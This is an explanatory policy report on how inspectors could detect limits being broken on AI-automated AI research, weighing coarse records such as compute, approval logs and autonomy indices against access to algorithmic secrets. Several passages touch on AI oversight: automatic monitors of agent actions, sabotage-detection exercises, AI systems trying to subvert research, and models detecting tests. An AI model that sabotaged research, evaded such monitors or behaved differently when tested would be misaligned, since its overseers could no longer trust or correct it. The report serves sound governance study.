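# How much algorithmic know-how regulators need to detect AI-automated AI research

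## What would a regulator be looking for, and which secrets lie near the evidence?

Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop AI systems, including by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers already give part of this work to AI and intend to give it more. Some researchers and company leaders want governments to limit the practice, or at least to be able to. Enforcing a limit would require inspectors to work inside companies that guard their methods from competitors and foreign states.

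The companies guard algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to build a better or cheaper model. An inspector with access to these secrets could follow the research itself, but one without it would depend on records of who did what, with how much computing power and with whose permission. People disagree about how much an inspector would miss by relying on such records.

### The work that AI would be doing

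A large AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. In training, computers adjust these weights step by step while processing enormous amounts of text, code and other data. A training run is one complete execution of this process. Training uses computing power, or "compute", which comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs. AI researchers look for changes to the training process that make the finished model more capable, cheaper or safer.

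*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits AI research into four stages. In the first, researchers come up with ideas to investigate, such as whether a technique would improve performance or what causes an odd behaviour, and decide which deserve compute. An AI system can generate and rank such ideas. In an early experiment the paper cites, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, and sometimes beat human experts. The second stage is experiment design, which in practice means writing and debugging code and assembling data. AI coding tools have made large gains here. The third is running the experiment, which involves spreading it over many machines, watching for failures and sometimes intervening. The fourth is analysis, and its results feed the next round of ideas. AI systems already draw the charts and look for patterns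 across runs.

Automation is a matter of degree at every stage. A company may use AI only to suggest hypotheses, or it may let a team of AI systems carry a project from the question to the conclusion. Internal agents matter most to an inspector. These are AI systems that a developer runs for its own work and that take many steps without a human directing each one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the working time of the company's internal agents at 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. It adds that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

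### Why some want limits, and who has asked for them

One worry is that AI progress could speed up by feeding on itself, as AI systems find improvements that produce more capable systems, which then find further improvements. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Chan and colleagues think at least some acceleration is plausible, though shortages of compute could dampen it. The evidence is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI helps to build the next generation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own suggested one. Amodei has inside knowledge of a laboratory that Epoch lacks, but he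 also runs one of the companies in question.

The other worry is oversight. Agents can produce more code and experiments than people have time to review, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But Chan and colleagues observe that AI systems also leave extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by humans.

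Calls for limits range from building the capacity to slow down to outright prohibition. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. IFP objects that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies.

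Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a much stricter proposal with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Their proposal is a draft treaty that includes a list of restricted research.

Amodei's September essay falls between these positions. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then with authoritarian governments. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asked for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One version of these limits is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic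 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

No ban on automated AI research appears to be in force as of early December 2026. Amodei's waiting period is a proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI, but it concerns the product more than how companies develop it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act does cover companies' internal use of their own models, but as Chan and colleagues describe it, the relevant duty is to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from that use. The closest thing to a working limit is Anthropic's plan to try a voluntary 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on future ones, which the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

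### Secrets and records

Most of what a company would want to keep from an inspector falls under three headings. The examples of them here are invented.

A training recipe is the set of methods, settings and stages a company uses to train a model. For example, a company might train the model on short documents first, move to long ones for the last tenth of the run, shrink each adjustment to the model at that point, and finish with two rounds of practice on problems with checkable answers.

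A data mix is the kinds of data used to train a model and the proportion of each, for example 55 per cent web pages, 25 per cent code, 12 per cent scientific text and 8 per cent worked mathematics.

An agent scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and divides work among copies of it. A scaffold might have one copy write a plan, pass the plan to ten other copies that write code, and record failed attempts in a shared notebook so that no copy repeats them.

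To see any of this directly an inspector needs content-level access, which is permission to read the code, training data, experiment results or agent transcripts themselves. (A transcript is the step-by-step log of what an agent read, wrote and did.)

Coarse records document how a company organises its research without including the technical content. A company may well keep most of them for its own purposes.

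Compute allocation is how a developer divides its computing among training, experiments, internal agents and customers. OpenAI has published some data on its own allocation. In August 2026 it restricted work on Astra, a model it suspected of having dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, within the type of training OpenAI analysed, the GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. A reader can infer that researchers probably moved their experiments to other models, but not what the experiments were or, because OpenAI gave only percentages, how many GPUs it has.

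An autonomy level is a grade for how much of a task the AI does without human direction or review. On a simple scale, grade 1 might mean the AI suggests code and a person decides line by line what to keep, while grade 4 might mean the AI does the whole task and a person reads only the conclusion.

An approval log records which human approved which action that an AI system proposed or took. A typical entry might show that on a given date a named engineer let an agent change the code that all the company's training runs depend on.

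A permission list states which actions AI systems may take and with what human review. The log is supposed to show what the systems actually do under this policy. Chan and colleagues give two contrasting summaries of such a policy. In one, AI systems cannot change production code on their own, and in the other, they can commit code to any repository.

### One night's work

Imagine a researcher asks an internal agent at 19:00 whether adding more worked math problems late in training would improve the reasoning of the company's next model, and then goes home. The agent starts several copies of itself, which propose sixteen variants of the data mix and write the code to test each on a small model. At 19:40 the agent launches sixteen training runs on 32 GPUs each. The total, 512 GPUs, is the most an agent may use without asking under the permission list.

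The runs end at 00:40. Two variants look promising, so at 00:52 the agent requests 1,024 GPUs to repeat them on a larger model. The engineer on night duty approves the request at 00:54, and the new runs finish four hours later. By 05:30 the agent has written a report that recommends raising worked mathematics from 8 to 20 per cent of the data during the last tenth of training. The researcher reads the report and at 09:20 adopts the change for the next big training run.

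| Part of the night | Technical content left behind | Coarse record left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Sixteen variants with the reasoning for each; the way the scaffold divides the work | One agent task, opened at 19:00 by a named researcher, autonomy grade 4 |
| Small runs | Code, data and sixteen sets of results, fourteen of them disappointing | 2,560 GPU-hours under "internal experiments"; no human action |
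| Larger runs | Evidence on whether the gain holds in a bigger model | Request at 00:52, approval at 00:54; 4,096 GPU-hours |
| Conclusion | "From 8 to 20 per cent, in the last tenth" | Report at 05:30; human adoption of the change at 09:20 |

A regulator can already learn from the right-hand column that a person chose the question and made the final decision, that AI did the design, the running and the analysis, and that the only human act in between took at most two minutes. Whether that breaks a rule depends on how the rule defines the forbidden activity. Nothing in this column would help a competitor train a model, but the middle column would help. Its last line contains, in a few words, a result that took the company some 6,700 GPU-hours to find, and knowing about the fourteen failures would spare a rival the same search.

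But the coarse records don't show whether the duty engineer read the request before approving it, whether the runs were research on a better model or a safety test that used as many GPUs, or whether somebody filed the larger runs under the wrong heading. The agent's transcripts would settle the second question and probably the third. Such logs make automated research easier to audit than human research, but they also contain its secrets, including the recipe, written out in full, which a week of conversations among human researchers would rarely produce.

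The columns also don't stay separate automatically. If the agent had named its job "maths-20pct-last-tenth", the approval log would now contain the secret. Someone has to design the record to stay coarse, for example by using fixed categories instead of free text.

### The dispute

One view is that effective detection will expose a company's most valuable secrets. An inspector who suspects that an approval was a formality, or that a label is false, has to read the transcripts to find out, and each additional reader raises the risk that secrets will leak to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. The companies take this risk seriously. OpenAI promises continued openness about its progress towards recursive self-improvement, but subject to "the need to protect security and proprietary information". According to InfoCom, Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside the companies also lists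 the protection of confidential algorithmic information among the measures he wants against China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks secrecy is already limiting access. In his view, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

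The other side answers that organisational records suffice. A limit on automated research concerns who does the work and who controls it, so an inspector needs the clock times from the imagined night but not the mathematics. The measures that Chan and colleagues suggest for confidential reporting to governments fit this view: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. None of them requires a company to disclose its recipe. However, Chan and colleagues designed these measures to track a trend, which is easier than catching a company that cheats, and they warn that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention.

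They also rate how sensitive each measure is. Among organisational records, they rate compute distribution and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions as "high" and permission lists as "moderate to high", although broad summaries would reveal less. So a regulator who asks only for coarse records is still asking for information that companies would rather keep private, and still has to protect it.

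Managed access is a compromise between the two positions, in which inspectors and the company agree in advance on what the inspectors see, for how long and in what form. In the imagined case, an inspector might use a company screen to read the transcript of the two minutes around the approval, with the percentages blacked out. The inspector would learn what the engineer had in front of him when he said yes, though perhaps not whether the engineer read it.

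## How does the wording of the rule decide what an inspector must see?

What an inspector needs to see depends on what the law requires or forbids. If the law requires a human to approve large training runs, the inspector can check most of what matters in the approval log. If it forbids any search for better ways to train a frontier model, the log is nearly useless, because the offence depends on what the agent was looking for. Lawmakers could write a limit on automated AI research in at least four ways, and each would require a different minimum of evidence.

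### Four ways to write a limit

An agent cap restricts how much compute a company's internal agents may use, or how long they may work before a human steps in. To prove a breach of a compute cap, an inspector needs GPU-hours divided by purpose. That division is hard, and Chan and colleagues list systems for classifying compute use among the things that still need to be built. A time cap is easier to check because the inspector needs only the start and end of each agent task and the time of each human action. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead proposes requiring companies to spend at least about 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers, which limits what is left for research. The group thinks that, with harsh enough penalties, interviews with whistleblowers and legal protection for them might be enough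 to check the split, though it would prefer auditors inside the companies.

An approval rule forbids agents to take named actions, such as starting a training run, without human approval. The inspector compares the computers' own list of jobs with the approval log. Any run without a matching approval is a breach, whatever its purpose. But the result depends on how the rule defines its terms, such as whether a five-minute test on a single GPU counts as a training run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this kind of problem about the phrase "critical safety incident" in a proposed US framework. It cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

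A results limit restricts what the research produces, for example how many points a company's best model may gain in a year on a standard index of capability. Amodei's September plan included something similar, with companies in democracies agreeing on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. An inspector needs permission to test the company's models, including unreleased ones, but doesn't need access to the methods behind them. However, the scores don't show whether people or AI did the research, so a company could break the limit through fast progress by human researchers, or stay within it while running a fully automated laboratory that progressed slowly.

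A content ban forbids research by its subject. The clearest example is *Article VIII* of Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty. It restricts five kinds of work:

- improvements to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop or use
- training methods that spread the work over many sites or suit consumer hardware
- approaches to AI beyond machine learning
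- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- better chip designs

A division of the treaty's international agency would classify each activity as "Controlled", meaning allowed but monitored, or "Banned", and could revise what each category covers as conditions change. The categories apply whether or not the research is automated, so someone who works out a better training method by hand has still done restricted research. An inspector has to know what the idea was to recognise the research as restricted.

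| Rule | Least detailed evidence that can prove a breach | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cap | GPU-hours by purpose, or the times of agent tasks and human actions | How much compute the company has and how it divides it |
| Approval rule | A list of the named actions that agents took, matched with the approval log | What the company lets agents do, and how closely people watch them |
| Results limit | Scores of released and unreleased models on agreed tests | How far the unreleased models are ahead |
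| Content ban | Code, training data, experiment results or agent transcripts | Training recipe, data mix, agent scaffold and failed experiments |

The middle column assumes honest records. A company that mislabels its jobs can defeat any of the coarse ones.

### The same night under four rules

If the law lets agents work for at most six hours without supervision, whether the overnight project that tested sixteen data mixes was legal depends on what counts as supervision. The agent began at 19:00, and the duty engineer approved its request for more GPUs at 00:54, after five hours and 54 minutes. The report was ready another four hours and 36 minutes later. The company obeyed the law if the approval counts as supervision, but broke it if only a review of the work counts, because the agent then ran unsupervised for ten and a half hours.

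If the rule says that no agent may start a training run without approval, the company broke it sixteen times at 19:40, even though its own permission list allowed all sixteen runs. If the rule covers only requests for more than 1,000 GPUs, it applies only to the later request for 1,024, which the engineer approved, so the company complied that night.

The project would not breach a results limit, because the company's best model was no better at 09:20 than it had been the evening before. The next big model, trained on the new data mix, might breach the limit when somebody tests it months later, but its scores would not show how much of the gain came from this one change.

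Under the content ban, the answer is the opposite. Raising the share of worked mathematics to improve the next model's reasoning improves the methods for creating a frontier model, so it falls under the first heading of *Article VIII*. Whether the treaty would ban it or only have it monitored would depend on how the agency classified it. The answer would be the same if the researcher had done everything by hand.

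Suppose the agent had instead spent the night testing sixteen filters that remove nerve gas instructions from the training data, at the same times and on the same GPUs. Nothing would change under the agent cap or the approval rule, but the project would probably be lawful under the content ban. The coarse records of the two nights could be identical, so an inspector would have to look at the technical content to tell the lawful night from the unlawful one.

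### Reading the research itself

The fullest account of how inspectors might do this is *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, from whistleblowers to sting operations. It builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement that Scher wrote with colleagues.

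Scher uses "restricted research" to mean research that an international agreement prohibits, for instance because it contributes to AI capabilities or threatens the system for checking compliance. (In the draft agreement, the term also covers research that is allowed but monitored.) He deliberately leaves open where the boundary should be, though the choice matters a good deal for his own mechanisms. One of them is software that guesses what chips are doing from their power draw, memory use and the organisation running the job. If an agreement banned all new training, the software would only have to tell training apart from inference, which is the running of finished models. But Scher writes that most realistic definitions are narrower, and that "ease of classification depends on how restrictions are defined".

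For the narrower definitions he describes three reviews that go into the content.

The first covers training code. Anyone training a model on a large monitored cluster would submit the code, and reviewers would check it for new methods relevant to frontier AI. The aim is to catch a discovery when somebody tries to use it. A group might find a better method in a small hidden data centre, but it would want large clusters to exploit it, and reviewers would then see the method in the submitted code. Scher says little about the difficulty of deciding which methods are new. Reviewers would have to compare each method with existing ones, many of which companies use but haven't published. A company would have to disclose its existing secret methods for the list of known methods, or risk an accusation every time it used one.

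The second review covers training data. Scher admits that an "improvement" to data might be hard to define in an agreement, so he suggests cruder tests: a cap on the share of AI-generated data, limits on which models may produce it, or limits on the subjects it covers. The result in the overnight case would depend on which test was chosen. If people wrote the extra worked mathematics, the new mix would pass a cap on AI-generated data but could fail a limit on subjects. Researchers have proposed methods for proving which data went into a model, but these are not ready for use.

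The third is the most direct for automated research, because it covers what the agents read and write. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, would scan every prompt, tool use and output on monitored chips for signs of restricted research. Many AI companies already scan for other prohibited uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be a small step. It would be much harder to prove to an outsider that the scan covers everything. Users or models could disguise the work, and because inference needs so few chips, the scan gives high confidence only if it reaches almost all the relevant clusters.

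Scher would have software do most of this reading and report only what is relevant to compliance. He gives model testing a smaller role. A sudden gain in capability would be a reason to investigate but never proof of a violation, because nobody can yet predict well how a change in development will affect a model's capabilities, and models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

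*Article IX* of the Yudkowsky–Soares treaty, on checking compliance, relies more on evidence about people. The agency could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work near them, track where they live and who employs them, and keep auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell from restricted research. Some of this can be done without reading any code. If forty former training researchers joined a firm that claims to forecast the weather, an inspector would have good reason to visit, but would then have to look at what they were building.

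Inspection can be less intrusive under a stricter law. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies must devote all their compute to outside customers. An inspector would check only that the chips are doing nothing else. Inspectors need to read technical content when they have to separate permitted research from prohibited research.

### What exemptions do

Hardly anyone wants to stop AI agents from testing whether a model is safe or fixing a payment page, so lawmakers will be tempted to exempt such work. Each exemption would require inspectors to determine what a piece of work was for.

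Under its voluntary 14-day wait, Anthropic will not apply a new frontier model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", as quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Coarse records could show when training ended and which jobs the model ran afterwards, but not what those jobs were aimed at, unless the company's own label for each job is good enough. Häggström complains that 14 days is absurdly short. But the wait may get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), and a company that has to hold back its best model for three months has more reason to label its research as something else.

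The AI Futures Project's longer version of the rule would let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do or assist AI research. The project says auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research, which it considers "doable with some iteration". It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Even without those exceptions, the rule would not cover ordinary product engineering. An agent that makes a model cheaper to run for customers also makes it cheaper to run in experiments, and I doubt that any label can distinguish product engineering from AI research in that case.

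A rule that ignored purpose would avoid the problem. If a company could not use its newest model for any internal work for 14 days, an inspector would need only the date and the identity of the model behind each job. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists a similar claim that outsiders might check without seeing weights or training data, namely that certain machines are running a specific model that has passed agreed tests. Amodo builds such checking tools, so it has an interest in their success. It adds that some tools work for only one kind of claim, so engineers need to know the rule before they can build them. The broader rule would also keep safety researchers from using the newest model for two weeks.

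Safety research is the hardest exemption to police. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and a company will always know more about the proportions than its regulator does. The Project therefore proposes that a company set aside part of its compute for safety work, 5 per cent at first and perhaps 25 per cent later, and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Inspectors would then mainly check that the work had been published, and would not have to judge whether it was safety research.

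This still lets some inspectors see content, since auditors with full access to the records would rule on requests to withhold any of it. It also discloses far more than an inspection would. The AI Futures Project recognises that companies might keep their current production code out of safety experiments for fear of leaks, which would make the experiments less useful.

Closing a loophole, like adding an exemption, can increase what an inspector must check. Under the 70 per cent rule, a company could sell compute to a friendly customer, who uses it to generate training data and sends the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would have companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Inspectors would then have to check where training data came from as well as count GPU-hours.

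### Two kinds of know-how

"Algorithmic know-how" can mean general expertise or a firm's own secrets, and an inspector who needs one may not need the other.

General expertise is what an experienced AI engineer carries from one employer to the next. It includes knowing how much work can be done in 2,560 GPU-hours, or that sixteen equal jobs followed by two larger ones look like a search that narrowed to two candidates. Inspectors need this expertise under every rule, because even a table of compute use means little to someone who can't tell a plausible figure from an odd one. A firm's secrets are facts such as "from 8 to 20 per cent, in the last tenth". Inspectors need those under a content ban, or where an exemption depends on the purpose of the work.

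Governments are short of general know-how. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Department of Commerce's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year, and has recommended a staff of 184, which comes to roughly $457,000 per employee. IFP says that managing a response to automated research would probably take substantially more. It would also place CAISI staff inside the leading companies to learn about their major research projects, their internal use of models and their attitude to risk. The proposal is mainly a way for the government to acquire people who understand what they are looking at, though staff would no doubt learn some secrets too during a year at a company.

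Without such people, a rule can go unenforced. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the proposed US framework requires CAISI to evaluate models before release but lets a company go ahead if the evaluation misses its deadline, so the requirement binds "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An approval log would be no more effective if it had a million entries and nobody had time to sample them.

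A content ban makes hiring harder still, because its inspectors have to tell a new training method from a trivial variation on an old one, and the companies want to hire the people who can do that. A note to *Article IX* cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. The pool of possible inspectors is larger than that, since recognising a good method is easier than inventing one. Technical tools won't make up for the shortage of inspectors soon, because by IFP's generous count barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification technology.

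### Do checkable rules miss the danger?

One objection is that easily checked rules target the wrong thing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an AI researcher from a survey of 25: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway progress that people fear.

Some evidence suggests that a compute cap generous enough for ordinary work would let many discoveries through. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the compute used to develop the new methods in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of those methods needed less compute than eight H100s, a standard AI chip, can supply, while each of the overnight agent's small runs used 32 GPUs. The AI Futures Project also criticizes its own compute shares, because a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models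 are still fairly weak, and that time would be more valuable later.

Approval rules have a different weakness: people can approve AI-written work without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues call such approval "meaningless". Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research work, and under its definition of "leads", a human approves the outputs but does not have to understand them. Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they can't, the work stops until they can. This would make approval better evidence of understanding, but the auditor would have to learn the recipe to ask the questions.

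The AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that limits risk. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe, and the law might cap that chance at, for example, 1 per cent a month. This addresses people's main worry directly, but it depends on the assessors' judgement, and a government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. A rule based on compute share applies to every company alike, and cheating on it is easier to expose.

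Scher reports that many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, and that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on scale, so someone eventually has to run a large test. If agents need permission for that test, a person still controls the step from promising idea to better model, even if the rule missed the small experiments that produced the idea.

How much the objection matters depends on what the law is for. If the worry is that people are losing control of the research, approval rules and limits on unsupervised hours address it fairly directly, and their weakness is that the supervision may be poor. If the worry is speed, a results limit measures the right thing, but late. Yudkowsky and Soares object to more capable AI whoever develops it, and only a content ban or a complete pause would address their concern.

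The researcher in the survey correctly says that nobody has found the level at which automation becomes dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on their automated research, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither has proposed a value at which limits would begin. Inspectors would not find that value by reading the recipes. *Article VIII* does not need one because it restricts every improvement, large or small.

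## What can coarse records show, and what do they miss?

An inspector who is not allowed to read any research has to rely on records the company keeps about itself to enforce a limit. Six kinds matter most: compute allocation, the share of the research budget spent on compute, autonomy levels, rates of human review, permission lists and approval logs. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of how much of their own research is now done by AI, so there is some evidence of how well such records work in practice.

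### Compute and money

Companies probably track their compute closely, since they have to plan large training runs months ahead. Chan and colleagues would divide this compute among seven uses: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to outside customers. Internal inference means running finished models for the company's own work, including everything that internal agents read, write and plan. If it grows faster than inference for customers, agents are probably taking on more of the research. The comparison is needed because a company that simply doubles in size will double both.

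In an invented example, internal inference takes 10 per cent of a company's compute in January and 20 per cent in December, while customers take 40 per cent in both months. Automated research is the obvious explanation, but the same figures could appear if engineers had found a way to serve more customers with the same number of chips, or if the company had given its staff a chatbot for writing emails.

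Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want companies to disclose a figure that would help with the emails: how much of their internal inference, averaged over the month before publication, goes to models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the company's research or infrastructure. They include models that the public can also use, since a public model can still write the training code for its successor.

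Any such figure depends on how the company labels its jobs. OpenAI's chart of the GPUs it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) covers the summer of 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra model. The chart shows Astra experiments between 20 July and 6 August. OpenAI says in a note that it used most of this compute to test new safety and security measures. That may well be true, but an inspector with only the GPU counts could not verify it.

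The capital share is simpler to produce. Chan and colleagues define it as

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for research and development}}{\text{total research and development spending}} \times 100$$

where the total includes pay, compute and all other costs. As AI takes over work from people, compute should take a larger share of the money. Companies already add up their research spending for budgets and taxes, and the tax definitions would make it easier to compare one company with another.

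The capital share is an imperfect sign of automation because it also moves for other reasons. A company that spends $6 billion on research compute, $3 billion on researchers' pay and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 60 per cent. If agents replace enough people to cut the pay bill to $2.2 billion, the share rises to 65 per cent. It also rises to 65 per cent if the company keeps all its staff and the price of compute goes up by a quarter. Bigger training runs raise the share too, though an inspector who also had the compute allocation could see whether the extra money went on training or on agents.

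The number of researchers isn't a reliable way to tell the cases apart, because a company that is automating quickly may keep hiring. As long as some of the work still needs people, AI can make each of them more valuable. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest also looking at how widely performance varies among researchers, for example through salaries or the compute each one controls. If a few people who use agents well far outperform their colleagues, the gap could show up before any fall in headcount.

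### Autonomy and human review

A company can record autonomy by grading each task on a scale or by stating how long its agents work without direction. For the second method, Charnock and colleagues ask whether people generally leave the models unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days. A larger share of tasks in the upper grades, or a move from minutes to hours, would indicate automation.

Grades depend on judgement, so two honest graders may disagree about whether someone who read a plan and typed "fine, go ahead" was directing the work. Times are more objective but don't measure how important the work was, so an agent that spends nine hours tidying file names scores higher than one that spends ten minutes rewriting part of the training code.

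Charnock and colleagues ask what proportion of changes to the training pipeline (the chain of programs that turns data into a finished model) a human expert reviews, and by what methods. A falling proportion would suggest that AI is producing more than people can check. The methods matter because "review" can mean anything from a glance to a detailed audit, as Chan and colleagues point out.

Figures that Anthropic released in September, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, show how much the review rate depends on what counts as review. An automatic monitor checks every action by the company's agents before it takes effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another automatic system picks out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of these go on to a person. The review rate is therefore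 100 per cent if automatic checks count, but if only human review counts, it is about one in every 2,000 of the transcripts picked out, plus whatever checking researchers do of their own agents' work.

Records of working time can make a review rate more informative. Chan and colleagues propose software that sorts what is on researchers' screens into activities, such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an AI and reviewing its output. If hours move from coding and experiment design to prompting and reviewing, AI has probably taken over work that people used to do. Suppose twenty engineers each spend an hour a day reviewing, and agents submit 1,200 changes a day. The company could report that people review every change, but the time records would show that they spend an average of one minute on each. The software can't measure how hard people think while reviewing, and researchers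 may object to a program that watches their screens.

Another remedy is to look at what reviewers miss. Chan and colleagues propose that the company take a random sample of AI-written code and analyses and record what kind of human review each item had, how much AI helped the reviewer, and what defects were found and when. If serious defects turn up later as often in reviewed work as in unreviewed work, the reviews are achieving little. This takes effort because many outputs mix human and AI work, and the company would have to label which parts are which. It also works better for code than for research papers, where people can disagree for years about what counts as a defect.

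### Permissions and approvals

A company that uses agents for research has to decide what the agents may do, so it can write a permission list without collecting new data. Chan and colleagues would list actions such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model, with the usual level of human approval for each. Charnock and colleagues would add actions the company forbids, such as letting a model alter its own weights. An inspector would look for actions that have moved from "needs approval" to "no review needed". Most coarse records describe work that agents have already done, but permission usually comes before the work, so a change in the list can be an early sign of automation.

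The list describes the policy, but practice may differ, for example if managers grant exceptions freely. The wording also has to be specific enough to be meaningful within one company but general enough to compare across companies, which is hard when their systems differ. And a looser list isn't always more dangerous, since by the time the list is loosened, an agent may make fewer mistakes than the people who used to approve its work.

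An approval log is a record of practice. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a short questionnaire to the sign-off for major decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams, though they do not propose the log itself as a separate measure. Staff would mark whether AI produced the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how they supervised it. If people adopt more and more recommendations unchanged, AI is in effect making more of the decisions. However, the answers are subjective, and researchers may prefer not to admit how much AI contributed to a major decision.

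The main weakness of approval logs is that engineers may approve requests without reviewing them carefully. An inspector can look for signs of this, such as the engineer in the imagined night who took two minutes to approve a request for 1,024 GPUs, or one who approves 300 requests in a shift and refuses none. Neither sign proves that the review was careless, because the requests may have been routine, and good agents may rarely ask for anything unreasonable.

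A direct test of oversight would show more. Chan and colleagues describe an exercise in which a company copies its research environment, instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments there or plant flaws in the code, and measures the percentage of attempts its oversight catches. An approval process that stops nine out of ten attempts clearly has some effect, even if each approval takes only two minutes. An inspector can use this percentage without seeing the experiments.

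### Anthropic's automation index

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index is an autonomy record for a whole company. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

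Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, to place its work on the scale. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4 in August and none had reached AL5. Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

The rise is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models did the rating. A model might overrate or otherwise misjudge the work of models in its own family, and a newer model might rate the same task differently from an older one. The source material includes only what people wrote down, so it may miss an hour of thinking or an argument in a corridor. A threshold can also exaggerate a gradual change. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest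 improvement in the agents could have moved them all to AL4 at about the same time.

An outsider with no access can check almost none of this. The scale is public, and *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes other developers could produce the same index with third-party validation. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that they will come from several organisations. These evaluators could grade a few hundred randomly chosen tasks by hand and publish how often they agreed with Claude.

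The figure of 26 per cent contains no secrets, but anyone who wants to check the grades behind it needs to read at least a sample of the messages, in which researchers discuss training recipes. An inspector could check the count of 30,000 agents without reading anything the agents wrote, by comparing it with the platform's own logs of when each agent started and stopped.

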